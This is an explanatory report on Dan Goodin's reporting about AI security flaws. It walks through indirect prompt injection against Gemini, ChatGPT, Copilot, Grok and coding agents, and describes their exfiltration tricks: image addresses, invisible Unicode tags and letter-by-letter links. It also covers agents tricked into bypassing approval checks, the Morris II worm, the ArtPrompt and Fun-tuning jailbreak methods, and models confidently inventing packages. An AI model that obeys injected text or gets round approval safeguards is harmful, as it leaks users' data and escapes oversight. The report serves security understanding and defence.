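# Dan Goodin's reporting on prompt injection, jailbreaks and AI security flaws

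## Who is Dan Goodin, and what kinds of AI security flaw does he cover?

Dan Goodin is the senior security editor of Ars Technica, a technology news site, and works from San Francisco. He covers computer security in general, including malware, espionage, encryption and passwords. Science Friday, a US radio programme, has a page for him, *Dan Goodin*, with segments on two typical subjects: a bug in the protocol that protects Wi-Fi networks, and "cryptojacking", the secret use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

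Since 2023 he has also reported on attacks against AI assistants and on how much AI helps hackers, while still covering his older subjects. A directory entry titled *Dan Goodin* lists seven of his articles from early 2025. Only two concern AI, one on attacks against Google's Gemini and the other on the iPhone app of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The rest cover breaches at Oracle, flaws in VMware and 7-Zip, Russian phishing, and the ways criminal and state hackers help each other. Much of his AI reporting resembles this other work. Some of the flaws below exist only because of how language models work, but others are ordinary security mistakes in products that use them.

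### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A large language model (LLM), the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program that is trained on text and produces text in reply to its input. An agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it read mail, open web pages, run code or take other actions. Someone who deceives an agent may therefore get it to take one of these actions, rather than just give a bad answer as a chatbot would.

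Prompt injection is an attack in which an LLM follows text supplied by an outsider as if it were an instruction from its user. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the outsider plants that text in content the LLM reads for its user, such as an email, a document or a web page. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) quotes a post by OpenAI's security chief describing this kind of attack, in which attackers "hide malicious instructions in websites, emails, or other sources" to trick the agent. The goal is often data exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it.

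People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. A user jailbreaks a model by giving it input that makes it produce what its maker trained it to refuse. Trained refusals are one kind of guardrail, a general term for any filter or rule that a company adds to stop a model from doing harm.

Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI homework helper that explains problems but won't give finished answers. A pupil asks it to summarise a web page about volcanoes. The page's author has added a line in white text on a white background telling any AI that reads it to answer in rhyme, and the helper writes the summary in rhyme. This is an indirect prompt injection, because an outsider deceived the helper. The pupil did nothing wrong and may never learn what happened. Later, the pupil tells the helper to act as an answer key, and it gives the finished answers. This is a jailbreak, and the pupil is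 the attacker.

Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a running file of posts on prompt injection, defines it as an attack on applications built on top of LLMs (*163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, 2026). The definition is useful because it places the damage in the application. Even if a model refuses every dangerous request from its user, the application can still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

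### Packages that do not exist

Other flaws need no hidden instruction. In package hallucination, an LLM recommends a software package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can exploit the mistake by publishing malware under that name.

Programmers rarely write all their own code. They use a one-line command to download ready-made code, called packages, from public registries (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. When an LLM writes code, it also names the packages the code needs, and some of those packages don't exist. An attacker can ask the same models common questions, find an invented name that recurs, and register a malicious package under it. The next developer who gets that suggestion and installs the package runs the attacker's code. Security people call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting,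 an older trick that relies on spelling mistakes.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often it could happen. They put coding questions to 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples. Roughly half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and an LLM wrote the others from the descriptions of popular packages. Import lines don't always show which package the code needs, because a module and its package can have different names. So the team searched the output for install commands, then asked the same model which packages its code required and, finally, which would suit the original task. They compared every name with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm from January 2024.

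The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445, or 19.7%, did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the thirteen open models, whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The overall rate mostly reflects the open models because there were more of them.

For an attacker, repetition matters as much as the rate, since a name that never comes up again is useless. The team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. When the researchers restricted the models to their most likely next words, which should cut out random slips, the rate of invented names rose slightly. This suggests that so many names persist because the false name is often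 the model's most probable continuation.

The work began in February 2024, and Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) already called these models dated in *Package Hallucinations*, a shorter account of it. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Aleksandr Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. In the November 2026 version, which checks every name against the live registries, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the smallest share of its package mentions, at 3.63%, and GPT-5.4-mini the largest, at 5.02%. DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the group, invented 4.80%, so the gap between open and commercial models has closed at this level, though the lowest rate is practically the same as in 2024.

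The comparison is rough. Churilov counted only names in install commands and import lines, whereas Spracklen's team also asked the models for lists. The old questions have been public since January 2025 and may have been in the newer models' training data, which would make their results look better. Churilov also did not test agents that can look up a package before recommending it.

Of 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 had been registered about six months later. Churilov did not inspect most of those packages, and researchers or defenders may have reserved some of the names, but at least one package carried malware, which npm removed. He had also accidentally left a list of names that all five models invent open to the public for those six months. The names on it attracted no more registrations than comparable unpublished ones, though with so few names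 only a very large effect would have shown. Perhaps more worrying, the models still suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had earlier removed as malware.

In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), which covers small models that people run on their own computers, half of the package names the models invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. This result and Churilov's can both be right, because his models are much larger and his count leaves out names that somebody had registered before the model produced them. Checking whether a name is in the registry is not an adequate defence, because an attacker may already have registered it. Spracklen's team had made the same objection. They also retrained models on examples free of invented packages, which cut the rate of invented packages by more than 80% but made the code noticeably worse.

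Averages over ordinary questions are also a poor guide to how a model will answer a user who starts from a false belief. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request that fooled 16 of 17 models, in which a user claiming to be on a deadline asks for help with an npm package that does not exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered with an install command, a usage example and a security tip. The model that made things up least often in the study attributed a different nonexistent package to Microsoft, which takes away the reader's reason to check.

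### Unsafe downloads and leaking data

People download AI models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and some model files use a Python format that can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reports about 100 models with harmful payloads, one of which gave a remote machine control of the victim's computer. Probably fewer than 100 were meant to do harm. JFrog, which sells protection against such files, thinks most payloads of this kind are tests by researchers or bug hunters, and when it connected a decoy computer to an attacker's server, no commands arrived. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog count of 400 such models among more than a million.

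Encrypted chats can leak too, and here the way LLMs produce text is to blame. A chatbot sends its answer piece by piece as the model generates it, and each piece, or token, is a word or part of one. Encryption hides the letters but not the size of the packet, so an eavesdropper on the network can work out the length of every token. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained LLMs to turn such strings of lengths back into sentences; they reconstructed 27% of responses accurately and inferred the topic of 53%. (In their preprint of March 2024 Weiss and colleagues gave 29% and 55%.)

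The team disclosed the flaw to vendors before publishing, and Cloudflare described its response in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*. The repairs have not stopped the leak. In *Whisper Leak*, two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), tried to recognise the topic of a conversation rather than the wording of the answers. They used packet sizes and timing to detect whether a user had asked about the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they projected that if one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic, a spy could identify 5% to 20% of those conversations without a false alarm. Padding the packets, sending tokens in batches and adding dummy packets each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. The demonstration covers only one topic, but an internet provider or a government would be well placed to train the attack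 on others.

The security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app were simply bad engineering. NowSecure (2025), a firm that sells app testing, ran the app on real phones and found that it sent some registration and device data without encryption. The developers had switched off Apple's protection against this, and one component used an outdated cipher with the key written into the program. The app also sent data to Volcengine, a cloud service owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, though Krebs on Security (2025) noted that NowSecure was unsure whether DeepSeek only rented the service or shared more. Goodin's headline, "DeepSeek iOS app sends data unencrypted to ByteDance-controlled servers", combines two separate findings. In the examples NowSecure published, the app sent the unencrypted requests to one host and the ByteDance traffic to another over an encrypted connection.

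Recall, which Microsoft announced in May 2024, takes a picture of a Windows PC's screen every few seconds and makes the text in it searchable. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that an early version kept this text in a plain database, which malware on the machine could copy. Microsoft postponed Recall, encrypted the database and made the feature opt-in before releasing it in April 2025. These changes don't protect people who never turned Recall on but whose messages appear on the screen of someone who did.

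In February 2025 the security firm Lasso reported that Microsoft's assistant Copilot could show material from more than 20,000 repositories, or project folders, on the code-hosting site GitHub that had been public, if only briefly, before their owners made them private. Microsoft's search engine Bing had kept copies that Copilot could still read. Their owners have to assume that others have seen any password or key the repositories ever held, and replace it.

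One apparent ChatGPT leak may have been caused by a hijacked account rather than by the model. In January 2024 a reader sent Ars Technica screenshots of strangers' conversations that had turned up in his ChatGPT history, including login details from a pharmacy's support system. It looked as though ChatGPT was showing one user's chats to another. After investigating, OpenAI said that someone in Sri Lanka had taken over the reader's account and held the conversations there. The reader doubted this because he had used a strong password, but he could not check because ChatGPT did not then show users a list of recent logins.

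## How do the attacks on AI assistants and agents work?

An LLM receives its developer's rules, its user's request and any email or web page it is reading as a single stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Every prompt injection exploits this weakness. The attacks differ in how the attacker's words get into that text and in what the model can do once it follows them.

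### How the instruction arrives

Depending on the user's settings, Google Calendar may show a stranger's invitation before the user accepts it. For *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) sent their own accounts invitations with instructions written in the titles. The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini, Google's assistant, about upcoming events. Gemini then fetched the events, including the malicious title. In one test the assistant read out abuse instead of the schedule. In others it promoted a Kickstarter project or deleted a meeting.

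The team lists 14 scenarios but relied on somebody else's demonstration for one of them, planting false information in Gemini's memory. It rated 73% of the threats as high to critical, but its scoring method raises that figure. The team set each threat's impact to the highest of four scores (financial, operational, safety and privacy) and based its likelihood on how easy the attack is, not how often anyone attempts it.

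In January 2026 the security firm Miggo reported a similar attack that used a calendar event's description instead of its title. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* says the injection created a new calendar event that leaked summaries of the victim's private meetings. Google had dealt with the flaw by the time Miggo published, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

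Attacks can also arrive by email. When a user asks Gemini to summarise a message, Gemini reads the email's HTML, including any text the sender has coloured white or shrunk to size zero. In *Phishing For Gemini*, Figueroa (2025) describes how a researcher used such text to add a false security warning to the summary, with a phone number to call. The email needs no link or attachment, so spam filters have little to catch. The attack works only if the victim asks for a summary and believes it. Google said it had seen no evidence of real attackers using the method (TechBriefly, *How hackers can weaponize Gemini's summary feature*, 2025).

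A suspicious reader can find white text by selecting it. But Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also contains "tag" characters that mirror the ordinary alphabet and are invisible on screen. Posey (2024) explains that at least some LLMs read them like any other text. Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer, told Ars Technica he found it "mind-blowing" that GPT-4 and Claude Opus could do this, according to Candid.Technology's *AI chatbots vulnerable to data theft via hidden Unicode characters*.

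The trick still worked in August 2025, when the independent researcher Johann Rehberger used it against Jules, Google's coding agent. According to Willison's summary, a task that looked harmless to the developer could contain invisible instructions for Jules. Another researcher, who posts as P1njc70r, seems to include a small example in that username. When Willison copied the name into his blog that November, it brought along a string of invisible tag characters that spell the beginning of an instruction.

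With AI browsers, any web page can carry the attack. In October 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser, published attacks on two of them, Perplexity's Comet and Fellou. Comet lets users ask about a screenshot, and Brave hid text in an image by making it too faint for a person to see. According to Willison, Comet opened the user's account page, found the email address there and sent it to an outside site. When Brave told Fellou to visit a page with plainly visible instructions, it opened Gmail, read the title of the latest email and passed that on.

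OpenAI released its own AI browser, ChatGPT Atlas, the same month. Within days, researchers showed that text in a Google document could make Atlas print a slogan instead of a summary. The injection worked, but the researchers did not use it to take anyone's data.

### How it takes effect and lasts

Google had anticipated part of the problem, so Gemini generally doesn't use certain sensitive tools while it is processing outside material. One of these tools saves facts about the user to Gemini's long-term memory for later conversations. Rehberger got around this restriction with a technique he calls delayed tool invocation. Instead of triggering the tool immediately, the injected text makes the user appear to ask for it later.

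In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks Gemini for a summary. Instructions at the top of the document make Gemini end the summary with an instruction to save certain facts about the user if they reply with a common word such as "yes", followed by a friendly question that invites that reply. This puts the conditional instruction into the conversation as part of Gemini's own answer. When the user says yes, Gemini treats the request to save the facts as the user's own, and the restriction on outside material no longer stops it. Gemini then records that Rehberger is 102 years old and thinks the earth is flat.

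A careful user could catch this, because the condition appears in the summary and Gemini shows a notice when it saves a memory. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low, but a false entry can affect every later conversation until the user finds and deletes it. Rehberger had reported the method to Google more than a year before the memory attack. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* recounts that he first noticed the weakness while testing Gemini's predecessor, Bard.

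Nassi and colleagues used the same delay to move an attack from one part of Gemini to another. A central model plans the work and calls on specialised agents for tasks such as managing the calendar or the smart home. Only the central model can start an agent, and it receives only the agent's output. This should have kept a manipulated calendar agent from affecting anything else. But the calendar agent's output includes event titles, so an invitation could pass a conditional instruction to the central model. When the user said "thank you", Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. On Android phones, it could also start a Zoom call that showed the user on video. The researchers tested these attacks on their own accounts and in their own surroundings.

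Stored text can also help an attack spread. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presents a worm made entirely of words. A worm is malware that copies itself from victim to victim, and the researchers named theirs Morris II after one that spread across the early internet in 1988. Morris II targets email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which keep a database of past mail. When the user wants a draft, the assistant looks up the most relevant messages and gives them to the model as background.

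The malicious email contains a jailbreak to make the model comply, an instruction to copy the whole text into its output, and a task, which in the tests was to collect private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant files the email in its database. Later, it retrieves that email as background for a new draft, and the model adds the private details and a copy of the worm. The user sends the draft, the next person's assistant files it, and the process repeats. The worm can't control where the draft is sent, so the private details go to whoever the user was writing to, and the attacker receives nothing.

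Cohen and colleagues ran the worm only in a laboratory, against an assistant they had built. They filled it with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are now a standard research dataset. In the revised paper, when the assistant used Gemini 1.5 Flash and looked up 20 emails for each reply, about one reply in five both leaked private data and carried a working copy of the worm.

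The attack's success depended heavily on whether the assistant retrieved the malicious email. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, a worm that opened with Wikipedia's first paragraph on Enron was retrieved 77.1% of the time, and one that opened with greetings only 19.5% of the time. Once the model had the email, the worm still copied itself and leaked data at the end of a chain of 20 assistants nearly every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

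A user who read the draft before sending it would see the added text, so the worm is most dangerous where an assistant sends mail by itself. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reproduced the attack on Falcon3, a newer open model. Even so, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as a worm observed on public email systems. *AgentWorm* (2026) calls Morris II's setting synthetic or narrow, and presents its own attack as the first to complete the whole cycle in a production-scale network of agents.

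### What the attacker can reach

An injection can steal data only if the assistant can read something valuable and has a way to send it out. Microsoft 365 Copilot can search its user's mail and documents. In August 2024 Rehberger published an attack on it, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks* describes. A malicious email or shared document made Copilot look for more emails and documents. Copilot then wrote an innocent-looking link whose address contained the stolen text in invisible Unicode characters, and clicking the link sent the text to an outside server.

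Rehberger needed the click because Microsoft had already closed an easier way to extract data. An earlier version of the chatbot loaded images from an attacker's server without any click, which could leak data through the image's address, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft has since patched the newer flaw too, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Fixes ASCII Smuggling Flaw* (2024).

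The image trick came back in May 2026 with another Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork. Its agents could email their own user without approval. When the user opened such a message, it could load images from outside servers, and the image addresses could carry links for downloading the user's files.

Anthropic had tried to block this kind of leak by barring Claude from visiting web addresses it had composed itself. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around the rule with a site that had a link for each letter. The site contained instructions for Claude to find its user's profile by following the links letter by letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer in the process. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on pages it had fetched.

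### Coding agents

Coding agents are attractive targets because they work with source code and passwords and can often run commands. In May 2025 Legit Security showed that a hidden comment in a project could take control of Duo, the assistant on the code-hosting platform GitLab, when a developer asked it for help. Duo could read any private code the developer could read, and its answers could contain HTML. The injection made Duo put that code into the address of an image, and the developer's browser sent the code out when it tried to load the image. Legit demonstrated this theft in a test, and GitLab blocked this method.

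Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, asks its user before it runs a command, but the user can approve a type of command for the rest of the session. Tracebit, another security firm, hid instructions in a README, the file that introduces a software project. The instructions led Gemini to propose a harmless search, which a user might well approve for the whole session. Its next command started with the same search but then sent out the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep keys and passwords. The software wrongly treated this as the approved command and ran it without asking. The same attack could as easily have deleted files. Google released a fix in July 2025.

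Approval systems in other agents have failed in similar ways. Willison lists two examples from the reports Rehberger published daily in August 2025. An injection could get GitHub Copilot to edit its own settings file and turn off approvals, after which it could run any command. Claude Code asked for approval except for a few network commands that look harmless, and those were enough to leak data.

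Restricting one tool does little if another tool can reach the same file. By default, Google's Antigravity blocks its agent from opening files that a developer has excluded from a project's shared code. These files often contain passwords. The firm PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that posed as a technical guide. When the restriction stopped the agent from opening such a file, the agent read it with a shell command. It could then send the contents to a site that Antigravity allowed by default, although anyone could use that site to record incoming data.

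The malicious prompt in the Amazon Q attack came with the product, so a filter for suspicious emails or web pages would not have helped. In July 2025 someone used an access token with too many permissions to add code containing the prompt to Amazon Q's extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, and Amazon shipped it in an official release. The prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said a syntax error had kept the code from running and that no customer had lost anything.

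In August 2025 attackers published versions of Nx, a set of tools for building JavaScript programs, that contained ordinary malware. The malware ran as soon as a developer installed one of these versions. It looked for AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI, started them with their permission checks off, and had them search for files likely to hold passwords or cryptocurrency wallets. It then posted what they found in public folders under the victims' GitHub accounts.

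This was a real theft, not a researcher's demonstration. The security firm GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct stolen passwords, keys and other secrets. But conventional code in the same malware also collected secrets, so the total does not show how many the AI tools added.

### Attacks on the models themselves

Two academic studies tested attacks on the models rather than on the products built on them. Those models are now long out of date, so the success rates are only of historical interest.

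ArtPrompt, from February 2024, is a jailbreak that hides a dangerous word in a picture made of keyboard characters, known as ASCII art. *ArtPrompt* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the words in a request that were likely to cause a refusal with such pictures. The five models tested were bad at reading them, and even the best, GPT-4, recognised only about 25% of single letters and digits. But a model could often guess the hidden word from the rest of the request, and its refusal training, which dealt with ordinary text, frequently failed to stop it from answering.

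The team put 50 harmful requests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the answer the highest score for harm. Plain requests succeeded 1% of the time on average. ASCII art raised this to 52%, ranging from 20% for Llama 2 to 78% for GPT-3.5. With only the single most effective font, the average was 36%. Even with the best of three defences, which reworded requests before they reached the model, 39% of attacks succeeded. Training GPT-3.5 to read ASCII art lowered the share of answers with the top harm score only from 72% to 64%.

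*Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves prompt injections against Gemini. The program surrounds an existing injection with 40 extra tokens and keeps changing them to make the model more likely to comply. It looks for the text *x* that minimises −log P(*y* | *t*, *x*), where *t* is the legitimate prompt and *y* is the answer the attacker wants. A lower value means that answer is more probable.

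An outsider normally can't calculate this for a closed model, because the company doesn't reveal the probabilities. But Google let developers fine-tune Gemini, or train it further on their own examples, and reported a "loss" for each example, which measures how far the model is from producing the desired answer. The team set the learning rate, which controls how much training changes the model, close to zero. Gemini stayed practically the same, so the team could use the losses to find which of 1,000 candidate changes worked best. Google returned the losses in shuffled order, so the team first worked out the order with a set of increasingly garbled examples.

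The researchers tried this on 40 injections from PurpleLlama, a set of security tests from Meta. Their versions succeeded 82% of the time against Gemini 1.0 Pro and about 65% against Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 42.5% and 27.5% for the original injections. The leaked losses account for about half of the gain. When the team replaced the losses with random numbers, the attack still succeeded 61.3% and 43.8% of the time because it tried so many variants. Attempts to send users to a fake password page mostly failed.

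Fine-tuning was free at the time, and all the attacks together cost less than $10. Each injection took about 16 hours on the older model and 60 on the newer one. In early April 2025, Google stopped allowing very small learning rates and required developers to submit examples in batches of at least four, so that an attacker could no longer match a loss to a single input.

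## How have vendors responded, and is prompt injection still unsolved?

Vendors have mostly blocked these attacks one route at a time. When a researcher shows that an injection can send data out through an image or a link, the vendor closes that route, but the model can still follow the injected text. OpenAI has done this more than once.

### The ChatGPT memory exploit

In April 2023 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that an injection could steal data from ChatGPT through an image's address, the same trick that worked against Microsoft's Copilot. That December OpenAI released a partial fix, which checked whether an address was safe before the app loaded anything from it. The check ran on the user's device, so each app needed its own, but only the web version got one. The iPhone app stayed vulnerable, and new apps for Android and macOS shipped with the same flaw in 2024, according to Embrace The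 Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

OpenAI had meanwhile given ChatGPT a long-term memory, and in May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could plant false memories in it. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. That classification had some logic, since a false memory could make ChatGPT mislead its user but did not by itself send anything to an attacker.

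In June Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined the two weaknesses. When a user asked ChatGPT about a malicious page, the page's text made ChatGPT save an instruction in its memory to add an invisible image to its answers, with the conversation in the image's address. From then on the attacker received everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT replied, even in new chats. The injection stopped working in July, and he found another that worked.

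OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, and Rehberger presented the attack at a conference on 20 September. The fix stopped the app from sending conversations out through images, but a web page or document could still write to ChatGPT's memory, and Embrace The Red advised users to check their stored memories regularly. Anyone who found another way to send data out could again use the memory to make the theft permanent, and the security firm Radware did so a year later.

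### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Radware's first attack, ShadowLeak, targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that reads web pages and the user's connected accounts to research a question. The attacker only had to send the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When the agent came across the email while working, it followed the instructions and sent private data to the attacker. Radware (2025) calls this a zero-click attack because the victim never has to open the email, although the victim must have given the agent access to the mailbox. The data left from OpenAI's servers, not the victim's computer, so an employer monitoring its own network would not have seen the data leave. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that it had a fix, and Radware published its findings on 18 September.

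Earlier attacks had given ChatGPT a link and told it to add the stolen data to the end. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT to open links only exactly as it received them, even if told to add something. On 26 September Radware reported a way around this, which it describes in *ZombieAgent*.

The attacker's email contained a ready-made link for every letter and digit, and one for a space. ChatGPT found the sensitive text and spelled it out by opening the matching links, one character at a time. It didn't break the rule because it didn't alter any links. Radware also numbered the links by position so that the attacker could put the characters back in order. For a block of ten characters, this takes 260 links for the letters and 100 for the digits.

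The rule did not account for the information carried by the choice of link. Picking one of 37 links conveys about five bits (log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2), and a patient attacker would need only two links, one for 0 and one for 1. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude later got around Anthropic's similar rule in the same way.

ZombieAgent also got past two restrictions on ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT could not use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected service such as Gmail, and it could not open an attacker's links from memory. But it could read its memory first and then use Gmail. Radware put instructions in a file, and when the user shared the file with ChatGPT, ChatGPT stored two rules in its memory. One was to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions before answering any message, and the other was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. ChatGPT then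 carried out the attacker's task before every reply.

In another version of ZombieAgent, ChatGPT sent the attacker the addresses it found in the inbox, and the attacker's server emailed the same attack to each of them. Unlike the Morris II worm, which spreads through AI assistants' own replies, ZombieAgent used an ordinary server to send the emails, which is simpler and lets the attacker choose the victims.

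Radware submitted its report through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack within four days. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report.

### The Grok attack

xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, has been less responsive. In 2024 Rehberger reported several flaws in Grok, including one that let an injection steal data. He answered xAI's questions for weeks, and xAI then closed every report as "Informational", according to the passage that Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes from him.

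In August 2026 the security firm Adversa AI published another attack, in which Grok leaked a user's conversation when asked to summarise a web page. The page contained encrypted instructions, the key, and a request to decrypt them. A filter that scans the page does not detect the instructions, because it reads text and does not run programs. Grok can run programs, so it decrypted the instructions, which then appeared as the output of its own code.

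Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) argues that a model trusts such output more than the same words on a web page. Earlier attackers used simple codes that a model can read without running anything, but it has to use its code tool to decrypt strongly encrypted text. The firm leaves open whether a simpler code would also have got past Grok's filters.

The decrypted text contained instructions for Grok to create another "decryption key", which was actually the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and prompts from the conversation. Grok then opened a link with this "key" in the address, without showing a warning or asking for permission.

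Adversa AI had told xAI about the attack on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa published its report the next day without the exact text needed to repeat it. Ars Technica also covered the attack and found that Grok was still leaking data at the time, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

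The attack succeeded in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, according to Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* (2026). With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 20% to 60%. The failures came from decryption mistakes, not from any guardrail, so a model that made fewer coding mistakes might well have leaked data more often. When the article appeared, there was no public patch, and nobody had reported real attackers using the method.

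Adversa AI used the same encryption to jailbreak Gemini, which then produced instructions for an incendiary weapon. The firm could not report this to Google because Google's flaw-reporting programme excludes jailbreaks. The attack had nevertheless become much less successful by August. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) notes that the researchers did not know whether new filters or a new model version explained the drop.

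### Vendors' warnings and the dispute over Claude Code

Some vendors warn users about prompt injection when they release a feature. In November 2025, Microsoft began testing agents in Windows 11 that can work with a user's files and apps. It warned on its support page that malicious content in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and cause it to leak data or install malware. Microsoft left the features off by default and advised people to understand the security implications before turning them on. The warning was honest, but it left the decision to users, who still can't see instructions hidden in a document as white text.

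Anthropic has shown much more confidence in Claude Code, its coding agent. In "auto mode", Claude Code runs commands without asking the user, while a classifier (a program that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) tries to block dangerous ones. Anthropic made this the default on most plans from 14 August 2026. Shortly before, Cat Wu of Anthropic had told Willison (2026), "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". An outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned seemed to support this. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026), it found that no prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in 72 scenarios, each run ten times.

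On 26 August Rehberger published an attack that worked in most of his attempts. He asked Claude Code to summarise a web page, which led it to download an archive of encoded records. Claude refused to run the decoding program in the archive and wrote its own in Python. But Python loaded a malicious file from the archive in place of a standard component, which ran the attacker's code. In a few runs Claude noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

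Rehberger ran three variants five times each. Crosley reports that they succeeded three, three and four times, or ten out of 15. Rehberger described the results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Anthropic told him that auto mode was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, called it a convenience feature with "a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". This is hard to reconcile with Wu's remark and Anthropic's decision to make the feature the default.

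Willison (2026) first presented the attack as a failure of Claude Code's protection against prompt injection. A commenter on the forum Lobsters objected that Claude had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Willison agreed, and on 30 August he added a note calling it "more of a confused environment attack". The commenter was right, because the attacker arranged the files so that Claude's own reasonable decisions led to the harm, and no outsider's text had to be mistaken for an instruction from the user.

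The evaluation and Rehberger's test measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. A developer whose computer runs malware is harmed either way, but the distinction matters for choosing a defence, because a model that never obeyed a stranger's instruction could still have failed Rehberger's test.

### The argument that the problem is unsolved

Vendors themselves have called prompt injection unsolved. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, did so when the company released its Atlas browser in October 2025, and that December the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it might never be fixed, a warning repeated by Arntz (2026), in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

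1. An LLM receives instructions and data through one channel and cannot reliably tell them apart.
2. Guardrails block the forms of attack that their makers know about.
3. New forms of attack therefore get through.

The first premise is the strongest. Adversa AI compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Nobody has found an equally reliable way to do this inside an LLM. Training can make a model more likely to ignore a stranger's instructions, but can't guarantee that it will.

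Developers can, however, build some separation around the model. Adversa AI recommends that a model with no tools or passwords read the outside material and pass only structured data, such as a date or a price, to the model that can act. This works less well when the user wants a summary, because a summary is free text and can carry an instruction. Nassi and colleagues' attack reached Gemini's central model through event titles, which are also free text.

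The second premise is true of filters that look for suspicious text, as the Grok attack shows, but it is too sweeping for guardrails in general. A model trained on many injections may also resist some it has never seen, and the Opus 5 evaluation suggests that this resistance, together with the classifier, can be strong. But even if all 720 runs were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises that limit to about 4%. The evaluation also doesn't measure the success rate of attacks that its scenarios left out.

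The third premise does not follow strictly from the first two, because a new attack may get past every filter and still fail if the model ignores it or, as Adversa AI points out, refuses to run the code. The best support for the premise comes from experiments in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The reported success rate of attacks had been near zero for most of these defences. The team adapted its attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

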